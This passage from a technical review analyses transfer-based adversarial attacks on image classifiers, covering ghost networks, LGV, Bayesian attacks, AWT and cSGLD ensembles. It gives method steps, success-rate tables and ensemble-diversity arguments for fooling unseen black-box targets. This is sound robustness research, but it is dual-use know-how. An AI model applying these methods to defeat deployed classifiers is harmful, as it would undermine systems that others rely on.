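| I-FGSM | no | 20.47 | 44.52 | 6.50 | 7.24 |
| LGV | yes | 45.20 | 90.80 | 14.20 | 18.08 |
| Bayesian attack, weights only | yes | 56.06 | 97.10 | 24.04 | 33.60 |
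| Bayesian attack, weights and image | no | 56.39 | 92.40 | 29.20 | 36.74 |
| Bayesian attack, weights and image | yes | 75.20 | 99.12 | 58.20 | 73.98 |

An attacker without training data can thus match the 2023 method's average by adding image noise. Extra training helps more than image noise on VGG-19 but less on the two transformers. Combining extra training with image noise more than doubles the 2023 method's rate on BEiT.

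Most of the final improvement comes from training on altered images. With the worst-case image term alone, the average is 74.33%, and adding the worst-case weight term at λ = 1 raises it only to 75.20%. Without the image term, the same weight term raised the average by about 8 points, so the two terms apparently provide much of the same benefit.

Li, Guo and colleagues point out that the image term resembles adversarial training. Making this term ten times stronger, with no weight term, raised the average success rate on five adversarially trained targets from 14.11% to 22.72%, but lowered it on the ten ordinary targets from 74.33% to 47.43%. An attacker therefore has to choose which kind of target to prepare for.

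### Retuning the weights for each image

All of these training methods need images like those the target learned from. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that an attacker may not have such images. They also argue that smoothing the loss around ordinary images may not help much around the altered images that appear during an attack. Their method, Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT), adjusts the network using only the image under attack.

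Let x be the original image and x_t the adversarial example so far. AWT uses the loss

$$L_t(w) = J(x_t, y; w) + J(x, y; w),$$

which is low when the network classifies both images correctly. Each attack step has four parts:

1. Move the weights a short way in the direction that raises L_t, to get a worse network ŵ.
2. Compute the gradient of L_t at ŵ, and use it to update the original weights in the direction that lowers L_t.
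3. Draw several noisy copies of x_t. For each one, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, move the copy a little towards lower loss, compute the gradient again, and take a weighted average of the two.
4. Average the results over all the copies, add them to the momentum total, and change the image as in MI-FGSM.

The weight changes build up from step to step, and the attacker restores the original weights at the end. In effect, the network trains against the attack while the attack is under way. A change to the image that works only because of a quirk in the current weights may stop working after the next update.

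Chen and colleagues motivate this with a proof that a small change to a network's weights has nearly the same effect on its output as some small change to its input. This would help explain why examples on a broad plateau of high loss transfer well. But the proof covers only vanishingly small changes to the weights, and separately trained networks usually have weights that are far apart. The proof is therefore a better explanation of why AWT should help against close relatives of the surrogate than of transfer to a vision transformer.

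AWT nevertheless does well on transformers. Chen and colleagues report average gains of nearly 5% on convolutional targets and 10% on transformer targets over the best earlier attacks. The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues allows a comparison with the methods that use training data (rates in percent, with a budget of 16):

| Target | MI-FGSM | LGV | MBA | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 91.5 |
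| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 90.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 80.6 | 96.5 | 86.5 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 28.0 | 53.7 | 60.0 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 35.8 | 60.7 | 75.7 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 58.8 | 87.3 | 81.0 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 55.9 | 82.1 | 81.3 |

ResNet-50 was probably the only base network for LGV and MBA, as with the benchmark's ghost-network figures, although the heading lists four surrogates. Inception-v3 is one of the four, yet LGV failed against it on almost a fifth of the images. That failure rate would be surprisingly high if the attack had used Inception-v3 directly.

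MBA is the strongest on all three convolutional networks, and AWT is the strongest on ViT and PiT. But AWT, unlike the benchmark's version of MBA, also averages over noisy copies of the image, which improves transfer without any change to the weights. It would be fairer to compare AWT with the extended Bayesian attack, which the benchmark's ensemble comparison leaves out.

### Data, computation and storage

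The next table compares the requirements for a ResNet-50, which takes 130 epochs to train from scratch. The third column gives training computation in ordinary epochs, so an epoch with two gradients per update counts as two.

| Method | Training data | Extra training, in ordinary epochs | Sets of weights to store | Gradients per attack step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | some, for batch normalization | 0 | 1 | 1 |
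| LGV | yes | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| Average of the LGV weights | yes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian attack, weights only | yes | about 20 | 2 | 5 in the later tests |
| Bayesian attack, weights and image | yes | about 30 | 2 | 25 |
| AWT | no | 0 | 2 | 4 for the weights, and 2 per noisy copy of the image |

With LGV, five epochs of extra training give nearly the same results as ten for most targets, and saving two networks per epoch instead of four makes the results only slightly worse. LGV's full extra run takes 7.7% as much training as the base network needed, and the 2023 Bayesian attack's takes about 15%.

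For the more elaborate methods, the attack itself can take more computation than the extra training. The extended Bayesian attack computes 25 gradients per step for 50 steps, or 1,250 per image. Attacking 5,000 images therefore takes 6.25 million gradients, about as many as five ordinary epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. LGV needs 250,000 to attack the same images. AWT needs no extra training, but the attacker has to retune the weights for every new attack, so it takes less computation than LGV only when there are few images to attack.

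### When a variant is more than a perturbation

An attacker can recover the base network by removing the random masks or factors from a ghost network, or by subtracting the noise from a noisy copy. All the learned information in these variants therefore comes from the base network. Extra training adds information from further batches of data, which SGD uses to update the weights.

A large part of LGV's success comes from replacing the base network with a better surrogate, rather than from variation between surrogates. The averaged LGV network is a single network that stays fixed during the attack, yet it raises the transfer rate on another ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 84.9%. That is about 40 of the 50 points that LGV gains on that target. The averaged network accounts for about half of LGV's gain on DenseNet-201 and about a third on Inception-v3.

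The Bayesian attacks also change the network's training objective. With the image term, the network becomes partly adversarially trained, which an attacker could not produce by adding random noise to ordinary weights. AWT is closer to a perturbation, since it makes one small update per attack step and discards all the updates afterward.

Even the retrained networks are not independent models, because they all start from the same w₀ and share 130 epochs of training before the 10 extra ones.

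## How different are the variants from independently trained models?

Independently trained networks start from different weights and usually end in different modes, which are separate regions of low training loss, whereas all variants of a base network come from the same trained weights. Li and colleagues report that ghosts of one ResNet-50 differ from one another as much as separate ResNet-50s do. But they measured disagreement between outputs, and erosion can increase this just by making the networks less accurate. In experiments that adjust for accuracy, variants of one network are much more alike than independently trained networks.

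### The test on ghost networks

Li and colleagues trained two more ResNet-50s from scratch, which gave them three independent networks including the base. They also made three ghosts of the base by eroding its skip connections. They then compared the networks in pairs on the ImageNet validation set, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If X and Y are the probabilities that two networks assign to the classes for the same image, this is

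$$\mathrm{JSD}(X\,\|\,Y) = \tfrac12 D(X\,\|\,Z) + \tfrac12 D(Y\,\|\,Z), \qquad Z = \tfrac12 (X+Y), \qquad D(X\,\|\,Z) = \sum_c X_c \ln\frac{X_c}{Z_c}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the two networks give identical probabilities and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, if no class gets a nonzero probability from both. On average, the ghosts diverged from one another about as much as the independent networks did, or more. Li and colleagues conclude that ghosts are accurate yet diverse models of the data.

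However, the divergence also rises when two networks predict the same label but give it different probabilities. Suppose there are only two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.6. Their divergence is 0.063, although both predict the correct class. Erosion probably changes the confidence of many predictions in this way.

Li and colleagues also write that diverse networks should converge at different local minima. Ghost networks are not trained, so they do not converge. Comparing two networks' outputs also cannot show whether they came from different minima.

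### Disagreement from damage alone

Li and colleagues set the erosion so that each ghost lost about 10% accuracy, while the independent networks kept theirs. An example shows why this matters. Suppose a base network misclassifies 20 of 100 images. Two damaged copies repeat those 20 errors, with the same wrong labels, and each adds 10 errors that the other doesn't make. Two independent networks, by comparison, each misclassify 20 images and share 10 of those errors, again with the same wrong labels.

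| | Errors by each network | Errors in common | Images on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two damaged copies | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Two independent networks | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The two perturbed copies disagree on 20 images, as do the two independently trained networks. The copies disagree only where the perturbations did random damage, and they keep every weakness of the base network. The second independent network avoids half of the first one's errors, which is the kind of difference an attacker wants.

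Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, derive a formula for how much disagreement to expect from damage alone. Suppose the base network has accuracy a\* on C classes, and damage changes each predicted label with probability p to another class chosen at random. If the damaged copy has accuracy a, then

$$p = \frac{(C-1)(a^{*}-a)}{C a^{*}-1}.$$

For a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy drops from 76% to 66%, p is about 0.13, so each copy disagrees with the base network on 13% of images. Two independently damaged copies disagree with each other on 1 − (1 − 0.13)², or about 25%, of images, even though neither has learned anything that the base network had not.

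Real damage is less even, changing wrong labels much more readily than right ones. Fort and colleagues found this when they fitted a more flexible version of this model to samples from a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes). In their best fit, damage that changes 10% of the right labels changes about 60% of the wrong ones. Much of the disagreement between variants may therefore come from images that the base network already misclassified. Li and colleagues measured divergence on the whole validation set but attacked only images that all their networks classified correctly, so their measurement could overstate the diversity available to the attack.

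### Adjusting for accuracy

Fort and colleagues correct for this problem by dividing the share of images on which a sampled network and the base network disagree by the sampled network's error rate:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{\text{share of images with different labels}}{1-a}.$$

In the example above, each damaged copy disagrees with the base network on 10 images and has an error rate of 30%, which gives it a score of 0.33. An independent network that disagrees with the base on 20 images and has an error rate of 20% scores 1.

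Fort and colleagues started from a trained network and sampled variants in four ways:

- moving the weights in random directions
- applying dropout with different probabilities
- drawing each weight from a Gaussian fitted to the last part of training, much like the diagonal version of SWAG
- drawing all the weights together from a Gaussian fitted to the main directions in which they had moved

They plotted diversity against accuracy for these variants and for networks trained from new random weights, using three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In every case, the independent networks had a better combination of accuracy and diversity than the variants. The gap widened with harder datasets and more powerful networks, which is discouraging for an attacker working with ImageNet models.

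Some variants lay far from the base network in weight space and still made similar predictions, so the distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. On a map of one small network's predictions, the variants stayed close to the training run that produced them, while independent runs ended far apart. Fort and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the variants lie within a single mode.

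They also measured Jensen-Shannon divergence, extended to groups of five networks, and obtained the opposite ranking to that of Li and colleagues. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes:

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one network | 0.155 |
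| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian along the main directions of training | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with each weight drawn separately | 0.034 |

The independent networks diverged about 2.5 times as much as the most varied variants and 11 times as much as the least varied. In this set of experiments, the intact network had a validation accuracy of 71%, and Fort and colleagues rejected random variants that scored below 65%. Their variants had therefore lost less accuracy than the ghosts, which may explain much of the conflict between the two results. The two studies also used different networks, test images and types of perturbation. Fort and colleagues did not test skip-connection erosion, so their results cast doubt on the ghost-network claim but do not directly refute it.

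A short extra training run, such as LGV's, saves networks that have the same starting weights and vary only through the batches they see. Fort and colleagues found that the two main sources of randomness in training, the starting weights and the order of the data, both make networks differ, but that the starting weights matter more. LGV's high learning rate should make its networks differ more, since Fort and colleagues also found that the order of the data had a larger effect at higher learning rates.

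Long training cycles do not fully remove the effect of a shared start. Fort and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for three cycles of 50 epochs, using a close relative of cSGLD, the method Gubri and colleagues used to collect surrogates. Networks from different cycles were less diverse than independently trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by a statistically significant margin.

### How many independent networks make equally good predictions?

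Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, express the value of an ensemble as a number of independent networks. They first average the predictions of k networks made by a cheap method. They then find the smallest independent ensemble whose averaged predictions are at least as good, and call its size the deep ensemble equivalent:

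$$\mathrm{DEE}(k) = \min\{\, l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{independent}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{cheap}}(k) \,\}.$$

The calibrated log-likelihood (CLL) is the average log probability assigned to the correct class, after correcting for general overconfidence or underconfidence. Interpolating between whole numbers of networks allows fractional scores. The score depends on prediction quality, so more disagreement among an ensemble's members does not raise it by itself.

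For this comparison, Ashukha and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The ranges below cover four architectures on each CIFAR dataset, except for dropout, which they used with only two:

| Method | Source of the variants | CIFAR, 100 networks | ImageNet, 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | random masks on activations | 1.1–1.5 | – |
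| Laplace approximation | weight noise shaped by the curvature of the loss | 1.1–1.6 | 1.0 |
| Variational inference | weight noise with a learned size for each weight | 1.3–2.6 | 1.2 |
| SWAG | Gaussian fitted to a training run | 2.0–6.0 | – |
| Fast geometric ensembling | networks saved during short learning-rate cycles | 2.9–9.5 | 1.5 |
| cSGLD | networks saved during long cycles, with added noise | 4.1–28.2 | – |
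| Snapshot ensembles | one network saved from each long cycle | 6.2–100 | 4.2 |

A hundred dropout networks predicted no better than one or two independent networks. Methods that follow a training run within one mode did better, but still matched fewer than ten independent networks. Only the methods with long cycles, which can move between modes, kept improving steadily on CIFAR with more networks. The score of 100 comes from a single architecture, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect they undertrained the independent networks for it.

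The ImageNet results are lower and more relevant to most of the attacks discussed so far. Fast geometric ensembling, which like LGV saves networks during continued training, needed 50 networks to perform as well as only 1.5 independent ones. Most of the benefit of adding independent networks also came from the first few. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, fell from 0.938 for one ResNet-50 to 0.823 for five and 0.788 for fifty.

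None of these ensembles consisted of ghost networks. Ashukha and colleagues trained their dropout networks with dropout, while an attacker usually adds dropout masks to a network that was not trained to tolerate them. In the VGG networks, Ashukha and colleagues also placed the masks only around the final, fully connected layers, where Li and colleagues had found that dropout did not help transfer. The other dropout architecture, a wide ResNet with masks inside its blocks, had slightly higher scores of 1.4 and 1.5.

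Varying the image improved predictions far more than perturbing one network did. When Ashukha and colleagues averaged a single ResNet-50's predictions over 50 random crops of each ImageNet image, its negative log-likelihood fell to 0.805, the same as for ten independent networks without random crops. Using variational weight noise as well as the crops left it at 0.805. This resembles the attack results in which randomly resizing the image helped more than adding random noise to the weights.

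Prediction quality is still only an indirect guide to how well attacks transfer. Gubri and colleagues adapted the score to attacks as T-DEE, which is the number of independently trained networks needed to match the variants' transfer rate.

### Why gradients matter more than outputs

An attack uses only the surrogate's gradient with respect to the pixels, so two surrogates with different outputs can still give the attacker the same information. For example, if images have only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, a network that computes the score 3x₁ + 1 and another that computes 3x₁ − 1 differ on every image. Both gradients are (3, 0), so the attacker gains nothing from the second network. Two surrogates can also have the same output on an image but different gradients. Networks that compute x₁ and x₂ give the same score to the image (1, 1), but their gradients are perpendicular.

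The usual measure of gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. If g_s is the surrogate's gradient and g_t is the target's, a short step of length η along g_s changes the target's loss by approximately

$$\eta\,\lVert g_t\rVert \cos(g_s, g_t), \qquad \cos(g_s, g_t) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}.$$

If the cosine is 1, the step is as effective as one computed on a perfect copy of the target, and if it is 0, the step is useless to first order. The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, so *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes gradient alignment as only a relative measure of transferability. Alignment is quick to compute because it doesn't require running an attack.

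Experiments support the connection between gradient similarity and transfer. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), the cosine similarity between gradients almost perfectly predicted how often attacks on one version of a defence transferred to other versions. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports a significant correlation between the two for every surrogate-target pair tested. But as the surrogates continued training, their adversarial examples often began to transfer less well while their gradients stayed about as similar to the target's, so other factors also affect transfer.

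The strongest evidence comes from *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020), in which networks were trained with an extra penalty on the cosine between their gradients and those of a reference network. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the average cosine between two VGG-11s from 0.38 to 0.007, while accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.2%. It also made the new network 55.8% more robust than an ordinary VGG-11 to MI-FGSM examples made on the reference network. For two ResNets, whose gradients were less similar to begin with, the improvements were only 22.4% and 17.4%.

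### How similar are the gradients?

The same experiments provide cosines for ordinary networks, and Liu and colleagues measured them between the five ImageNet classifiers in their 2016 study:

| Pair of networks | Dataset | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Independent VGG-11s | CIFAR-10 | 0.38 |
| Independent ResNet-32s | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 |
| Independent ResNet-20s | CIFAR-10 | 0.13 |
| VGG-16s fine-tuned from one pretrained network | ImageNet | 0.52 |
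| ResNets of different depths | ImageNet | 0.03–0.04 |
| Other pairs of different architectures | ImageNet | 0.01–0.02 |

Even a cosine of 0.03 is more than chance. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the cosine between two random directions in a space with that many dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.003. Real gradients are not random directions, so this comparison somewhat overstates how far 0.03 is above chance, but small cosines can still matter over many steps. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduces an attack designed to find weaknesses that several surrogates share. The attack raised the average cosine between surrogates and unseen targets only from 0.024 to 0.032.

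The fine-tuned VGG-16s are the closest in the table to variants of one base network. Jalwana and colleagues started from the same pretrained network each time, gave it new final layers and trained those. Their cosine of 0.52 is far above the others on ImageNet, as expected for networks with a common origin. But the comparison is rough, because the other ImageNet pairs have different architectures and the other same-architecture pairs come from CIFAR-10.

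*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) examines gradients in networks that use dropout or random weights. Averaging over more random samples during the attack brought the attack's direction closer to the target network's gradient. But the surrogate and the target were versions of the same stochastic network, so the result does not show how well the averaged direction would work against an independently trained model.

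None of these studies compares the gradients of perturbed copies with those of independent networks of the same architecture. Doing so would take little computation, but measuring the cosine between copies would not be enough, because noise can make gradients look diverse, as damage can for outputs. If each copy's gradient were the base network's gradient plus random noise 2.4 times as long, the cosine between two copies would be about 1/(1 + 2.4²), or 0.15, the same as between independent ResNet-32s.

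The two kinds of diversity have different effects when an attacker averages the gradients. Suppose N independent surrogates and the target all have gradients of equal length, with a cosine of ρ between every pair. The cosine between the surrogates' average gradient and the target's is then

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/N}}.$$

With ρ at 0.15, averaging the gradients of ten independent surrogates raises the cosine with the target's gradient from 0.15 to 0.31, because the differences between the surrogates partly cancel and leave what they share with the target. Averaging noisy copies of one network removes the noise but keeps everything specific to that network's gradient, so the cosine never rises above 0.15. A useful test would therefore measure how closely the average gradient of several copies matches that of a separately trained network.

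An attacker cannot run this test on the real target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) suggests measuring similarity among the attacker's own networks instead, because angles between gradients obey the triangle inequality. At the angles typical of separate networks, the inequality gives only loose bounds. For example, if a surrogate's gradient is 60° from a reference network's gradient, which is 81° from the target's (a cosine of 0.15), the surrogate's gradient could be anywhere from 21° to 141° from the target's.

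Li and colleagues found that using a new ghost at every step works better than attacking the intact base network. The noisy-copy model implies that attacking ghosts should work no better, so it must also be incomplete.

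## How many independent models of the same architecture is a virtual ensemble worth?

The most direct way to value a virtual ensemble is to compare the transfer rates of attacks made with it and attacks made with independently trained networks. When the target is another ResNet-50, ghosts or noisy copies of one ResNet-50 seem to be worth about two independent networks. Networks saved during one long training run that repeatedly restarts its learning rate are worth four to six.

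### Thirty ghosts against three trained networks

Li and colleagues used the three separately trained ResNet-50s from their test of output diversity in six attacks, labelled M1 to M6, with the same images, budget and number of steps as in S1 to S5. The table shows average transfer rates over nine targets, in percent:

| | Attacked at each step | Trained networks | Different surrogates in ten steps | Relative computation | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
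|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | the intact base network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25.5 | 37.2 |
| M2 | all three intact networks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33.6 | 46.8 |
| M3 | three ghosts of the base, the same throughout | 1 | 3 | 3 | 28.9 | 37.2 |
| M4 | one ghost of each trained network, the same throughout | 3 | 3 | 3 | 26.3 | 40.8 |
| M5 | three new ghosts of the base | 1 | 30 | 3 | 38.3 | 52.5 |
| M6 | one new ghost of each trained network | 3 | 30 | 3 | 41.1 | 54.3 |

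With momentum, thirty ghost networks made from one network (M5) beat three intact networks (M2) using the same amount of computation. Li and colleagues report a lead of 6.70 points in their text, but the figures in their table differ by 5.7. They take the result as support for their view that the number of networks matters more than independent training.

This comparison favors M5, though, because each of its three branches attacks ten different ghosts, one per step, while each branch of M2 attacks the same network ten times. A fair comparison would need thirty independent ResNet-50s, also used one per step, and Li and colleagues had only three. M3, which keeps the same ghosts throughout, reaches only 37.2%, no better than the intact base network and well below the three trained ones. Many ghosts can therefore beat a few trained networks, even though each ghost is worth much less than a trained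 network.

Comparing M5 with M6 is fairer, because both use thirty ghosts and the same amount of computation. Spreading the ghosts over three trained networks instead of one adds only 1.8 points with momentum and 2.8 without it. Adding the same two networks to the intact base (M1 to M2) adds 9.6 points with momentum. M2's extra computation cannot explain that gain, since repeating an intact network at the same step adds nothing. So ghosts apparently provide much of the benefit of two more trained networks, at least for these targets.

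The small differences are less certain. M4 beats M3 by 3.6 points with momentum but loses by 2.6 without it, perhaps because each attack depends on only three draws of the random skip factors. M6 averages over many more draws but still relies on one set of trained networks. In their work on scaling laws, Liu and colleagues found that success rates vary a lot with the choice of models when there are few surrogates. Their models had different architectures, so success rates should vary less with three ResNet-50s, but Li and colleagues give no margin of error for the 1.8 points.

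The nine targets also include the base ResNet-50 itself, which the attacker already has. M1 fooled it 99.6% of the time, judging by the single-network averages with and without it. If M2, M5 and M6 did about as well, leaving it out would widen M5's lead over M2 to about 6.4 points and M6's lead over M5 to about 2.0. None of the other eight targets is a ResNet-50, so these experiments don't measure transfer to a separately trained network of the same architecture.

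### Counting in independent networks

Gubri and colleagues did measure same-architecture transfer in their 2020 paper, and used T-DEE to express the results. If R(l) is the transfer rate of an attack on l independently trained networks, the T-DEE of a virtual ensemble with transfer rate R_v is the value of l for which

$$R(l) = R_v,$$

with straight lines between whole numbers of networks. Suppose, with invented figures, that three independent networks give a transfer rate of 60% and four give 68%. A virtual ensemble that reaches 66% is three quarters of the way from 60 to 68, so its T-DEE is

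$$3 + \frac{66-60}{68-60} = 3.75.$$

Independently trained networks are a natural benchmark when the attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure, because the target then comes from the same distribution as the surrogates. With unlimited computing power, an attacker could train enough networks to approximate the whole distribution, and no other set of surrogates would do better on average. Gubri and colleagues add the important condition that the attack must find the best example for those surrogates.

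The same gain in transfer rate adds more to T-DEE when the rate is already high. On ImageNet, a second ResNet-50 raised the transfer rate of I-FGSM from 57.8% to 74.3%, but going from five networks to fifteen raised it only from 92.8% to 98.3%. One percentage point therefore corresponds to about 0.06 networks in the first range and nearly two in the second. T-DEE also makes little sense if adding independent networks does not increase the transfer rate. Gubri and colleagues encountered this problem once, with a single-step attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

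### One long training run with restarts

The method that Gubri and colleagues tested, cSGLD (cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics), lies between perturbing one network and training many. It divides a training run into cycles. Within each cycle, the learning rate falls from a high starting value α₀ to almost zero:

$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\big(1 + \cos \pi s\big),$$

where s is the fraction of the cycle that has passed. The next cycle starts at α₀ again, with the weights from the end of the last one. The sudden increase pushes the weights out of the region where they had settled, and they can settle in another mode as the rate falls.

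On ImageNet, each cycle lasted 45 epochs, and the learning rate fell from α₀ = 0.1 to about 0.001 by the last three. During those three epochs, the method added random noise to the weight updates, so that the weights kept moving around the mode instead of settling at its lowest point, and it saved a network after each epoch. Five cycles gave fifteen networks. Gubri and colleagues interpret them as approximate draws from the posterior, both within and across modes.

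They attacked the saved networks one per step, in random order, for 50 steps, and did the same with independent ResNet-50s. The target was another ResNet-50, which someone else had trained. With a budget of 4, the transfer rates in percent were:

| Surrogates | Training epochs | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 independent network | 130 | 44.6 | 57.8 | 63.7 |
| 2 independent networks | 260 | 53.9 | 74.3 | 79.3 |
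| 5 independent networks | 650 | 65.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
| 15 independent networks | 1,950 | 76.6 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 15 cSGLD networks | 225 | 67.2 | 90.8 | 93.6 |

Fifteen cSGLD networks do slightly worse than five independent ones on both iterative attacks and slightly better on FGSM. They do clearly worse than fifteen independent networks. I-FGSM fails on 9.2% of images with the cSGLD networks and 1.7% with the independent ones.

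The T-DEE scores cover four attacks, each run both with a cap on the change to each pixel value and with a cap on the overall length of the change (its L2 norm). PGD here means I-FGSM repeated from five random starting points.

| Attack | ImageNet, per-pixel cap | ImageNet, length cap | CIFAR-10, per-pixel cap | CIFAR-10, length cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.8 | above 15 |
| MI-FGSM | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
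| PGD | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 | above 15 |
| FGSM | 6.0 | 5.8 | 8.7 | above 15 |

On ImageNet, matching cSGLD's transfer rate took 4.3 to 6.0 independent networks. cSGLD's 225 epochs took as much training as 1.73 ordinary ResNet-50s, so the independent ensemble needs 2.5 to 3.5 times as much training. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a PreResNet-110 (a residual network with 110 layers), and six cycles gave thirty networks in 300 epochs. One ordinary network also took 300 epochs, so the ratio of training equals the T-DEE.

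The high scores for FGSM require more computation during the attack, because a single-step attack has to compute the gradients of all the networks at once. On ImageNet, this takes fifteen gradients for cSGLD, compared with about six for the equivalent independent ensemble.

### Why some scores exceed fifteen

A score above 15 means that attacks on fifteen independent networks transferred less often than attacks on cSGLD. On CIFAR-10 with a length cap, I-FGSM reached 92.4% with cSGLD but only 62.1% with fifteen independent networks. With a per-pixel cap, the same fifteen networks reached 97.8%, and cSGLD reached 92.7%. Because the independent networks did so well under the per-pixel cap, their low result under the length cap is very unlikely to come from their being a poor sample of targets.

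Gubri and colleagues attribute the difference to vanishing gradients. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the network's score for class c is

$$p_c - 1 \ \text{ for the correct class}, \qquad p_c \ \text{ for every other class},$$

where p_c is the predicted probability. If a network is almost certain of the correct class, all these numbers are close to zero, and so is the gradient that reaches the pixels. An attack with a per-pixel cap uses only the gradient's signs, so even a tiny gradient can guide it. An attack with a length cap divides the gradient by its length, which probably fails when the length falls below the software's numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

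On CIFAR-10, 59% of the gradients of ordinary networks were shorter than that, compared with 3% for cSGLD networks. On ImageNet the shares were only 0.11% and 0.06%, and the two kinds of cap give similar scores. Momentum lowers the CIFAR-10 score to 5.6, possibly because it rescales each gradient before adding it to the running total. The pattern is more extreme on MNIST, where about 91% of the gradients of ordinary networks vanished and every score with a length cap was above 15.

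The extreme scores therefore measure how badly the attack on the independent networks failed. An attacker could avoid this failure by rescaling the gradients or using a different loss. On CIFAR-10, the scores of 2.9 to 3.8 for iterative attacks with a per-pixel cap better indicate how well cSGLD represents unseen networks.

### One mode or several

Gubri and colleagues also compared cSGLD with other ways of collecting networks. The target was again another network of the same architecture. Like cSGLD, snapshot ensembles use long cycles and can visit several modes, while SWAG and fast geometric ensembling stay near a single mode.

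On CIFAR-10, fast geometric ensembling did best once it had enough training, ahead of both methods that visit several modes. But on ImageNet, it did much worse than cSGLD, snapshot ensembles and independent networks. SWAG was efficient there but also did much worse than cSGLD and snapshot ensembles.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ in how the cSGLD ensemble improved as it grew. On CIFAR-10, the transfer rate rose from 76.6% to 81.6% when the ensemble moved from the first cycle to the second, and then to 87.2% as the second cycle added more networks. More networks from the same mode therefore helped about as much as reaching a new one. On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from new modes.

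Gubri and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape depends on the dataset. On small datasets, low-loss paths connect the modes of separately trained networks, and the regions around different modes may be similar. On larger datasets, the modes may be less well connected and differ more, so an attacker would need models from several of them.

The ImageNet networks may also have stayed too close to their starting weights because the training steps were so small. Fast geometric ensembling used learning rates of up to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 but only up to 0.0001 on ImageNet, fifty times lower. SWAG's learning rate was ten times lower on ImageNet, and it collected weights for 10 epochs instead of 140.

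LGV's results support this explanation. Its much higher learning rate of 0.05 moves the weights further, though they may not stay near one mode, and its attacks transferred to another ResNet-50 on ImageNet 95.4% of the time.

The same caution applies to prediction quality. The ImageNet networks for fast geometric ensembling came from Ashukha and colleagues, so the low score of 1.5 for fifty of these networks also reflects the low learning rate. Ashukha and colleagues also suspect poor settings for snapshot ensembles, which stopped improving early on ImageNet but not on CIFAR. They found that methods of this kind needed two to five times fewer training epochs on CIFAR than independent networks of equal quality, but could save no epochs with badly chosen settings.

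### Why more copies stop helping

On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues found no steady gains beyond 6 cycles of cSGLD, 7 snapshot networks, 17 SWAG networks or 35 networks from fast geometric ensembling. They suspect the networks were too correlated.

A simple model shows why correlation sets a ceiling. Suppose each network's gradient consists of a part common to all networks of that architecture and a deviation peculiar to the network. Only the common part helps against an unseen target. With N independent networks, averaging cancels the deviations and reduces their variance to 1/N of its original size. Now suppose the N networks all come from one mode and share a fraction r of the deviation's variance. The variance left after averaging is

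$$r + \frac{1-r}{N},$$

and the ensemble is worth as many independent networks as the inverse of this number. Averaging removes only the unshared part, so the ensemble can never be worth more than 1/r networks. If r is 0.6, fifteen networks from one mode are worth 1.6 independent networks, and a million are worth 1.7.

Visiting M modes and saving K networks from each also averages out the shared parts:

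$$\frac{r}{M} + \frac{1-r}{MK}.$$

With the same r, five modes of three networks leave a variance of 0.147, so these fifteen networks are worth 6.8 independent ones. The model slightly overestimates cSGLD because it treats the modes as independent, although each cycle starts from the weights of the last. Transfer rates also may not follow the gradient's variance exactly. Still, the model explains why fifteen networks from several modes can be worth much more than fifteen from one.

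The prediction scores of Ashukha and colleagues show such ceilings, though they measure a different quantity. These are the numbers of independent VGG-16s that made equally good predictions on CIFAR-100:

| Method | 5 networks | 10 networks | 50 networks | 100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| SWAG | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
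| cSGLD | 1.8 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 28.2 |
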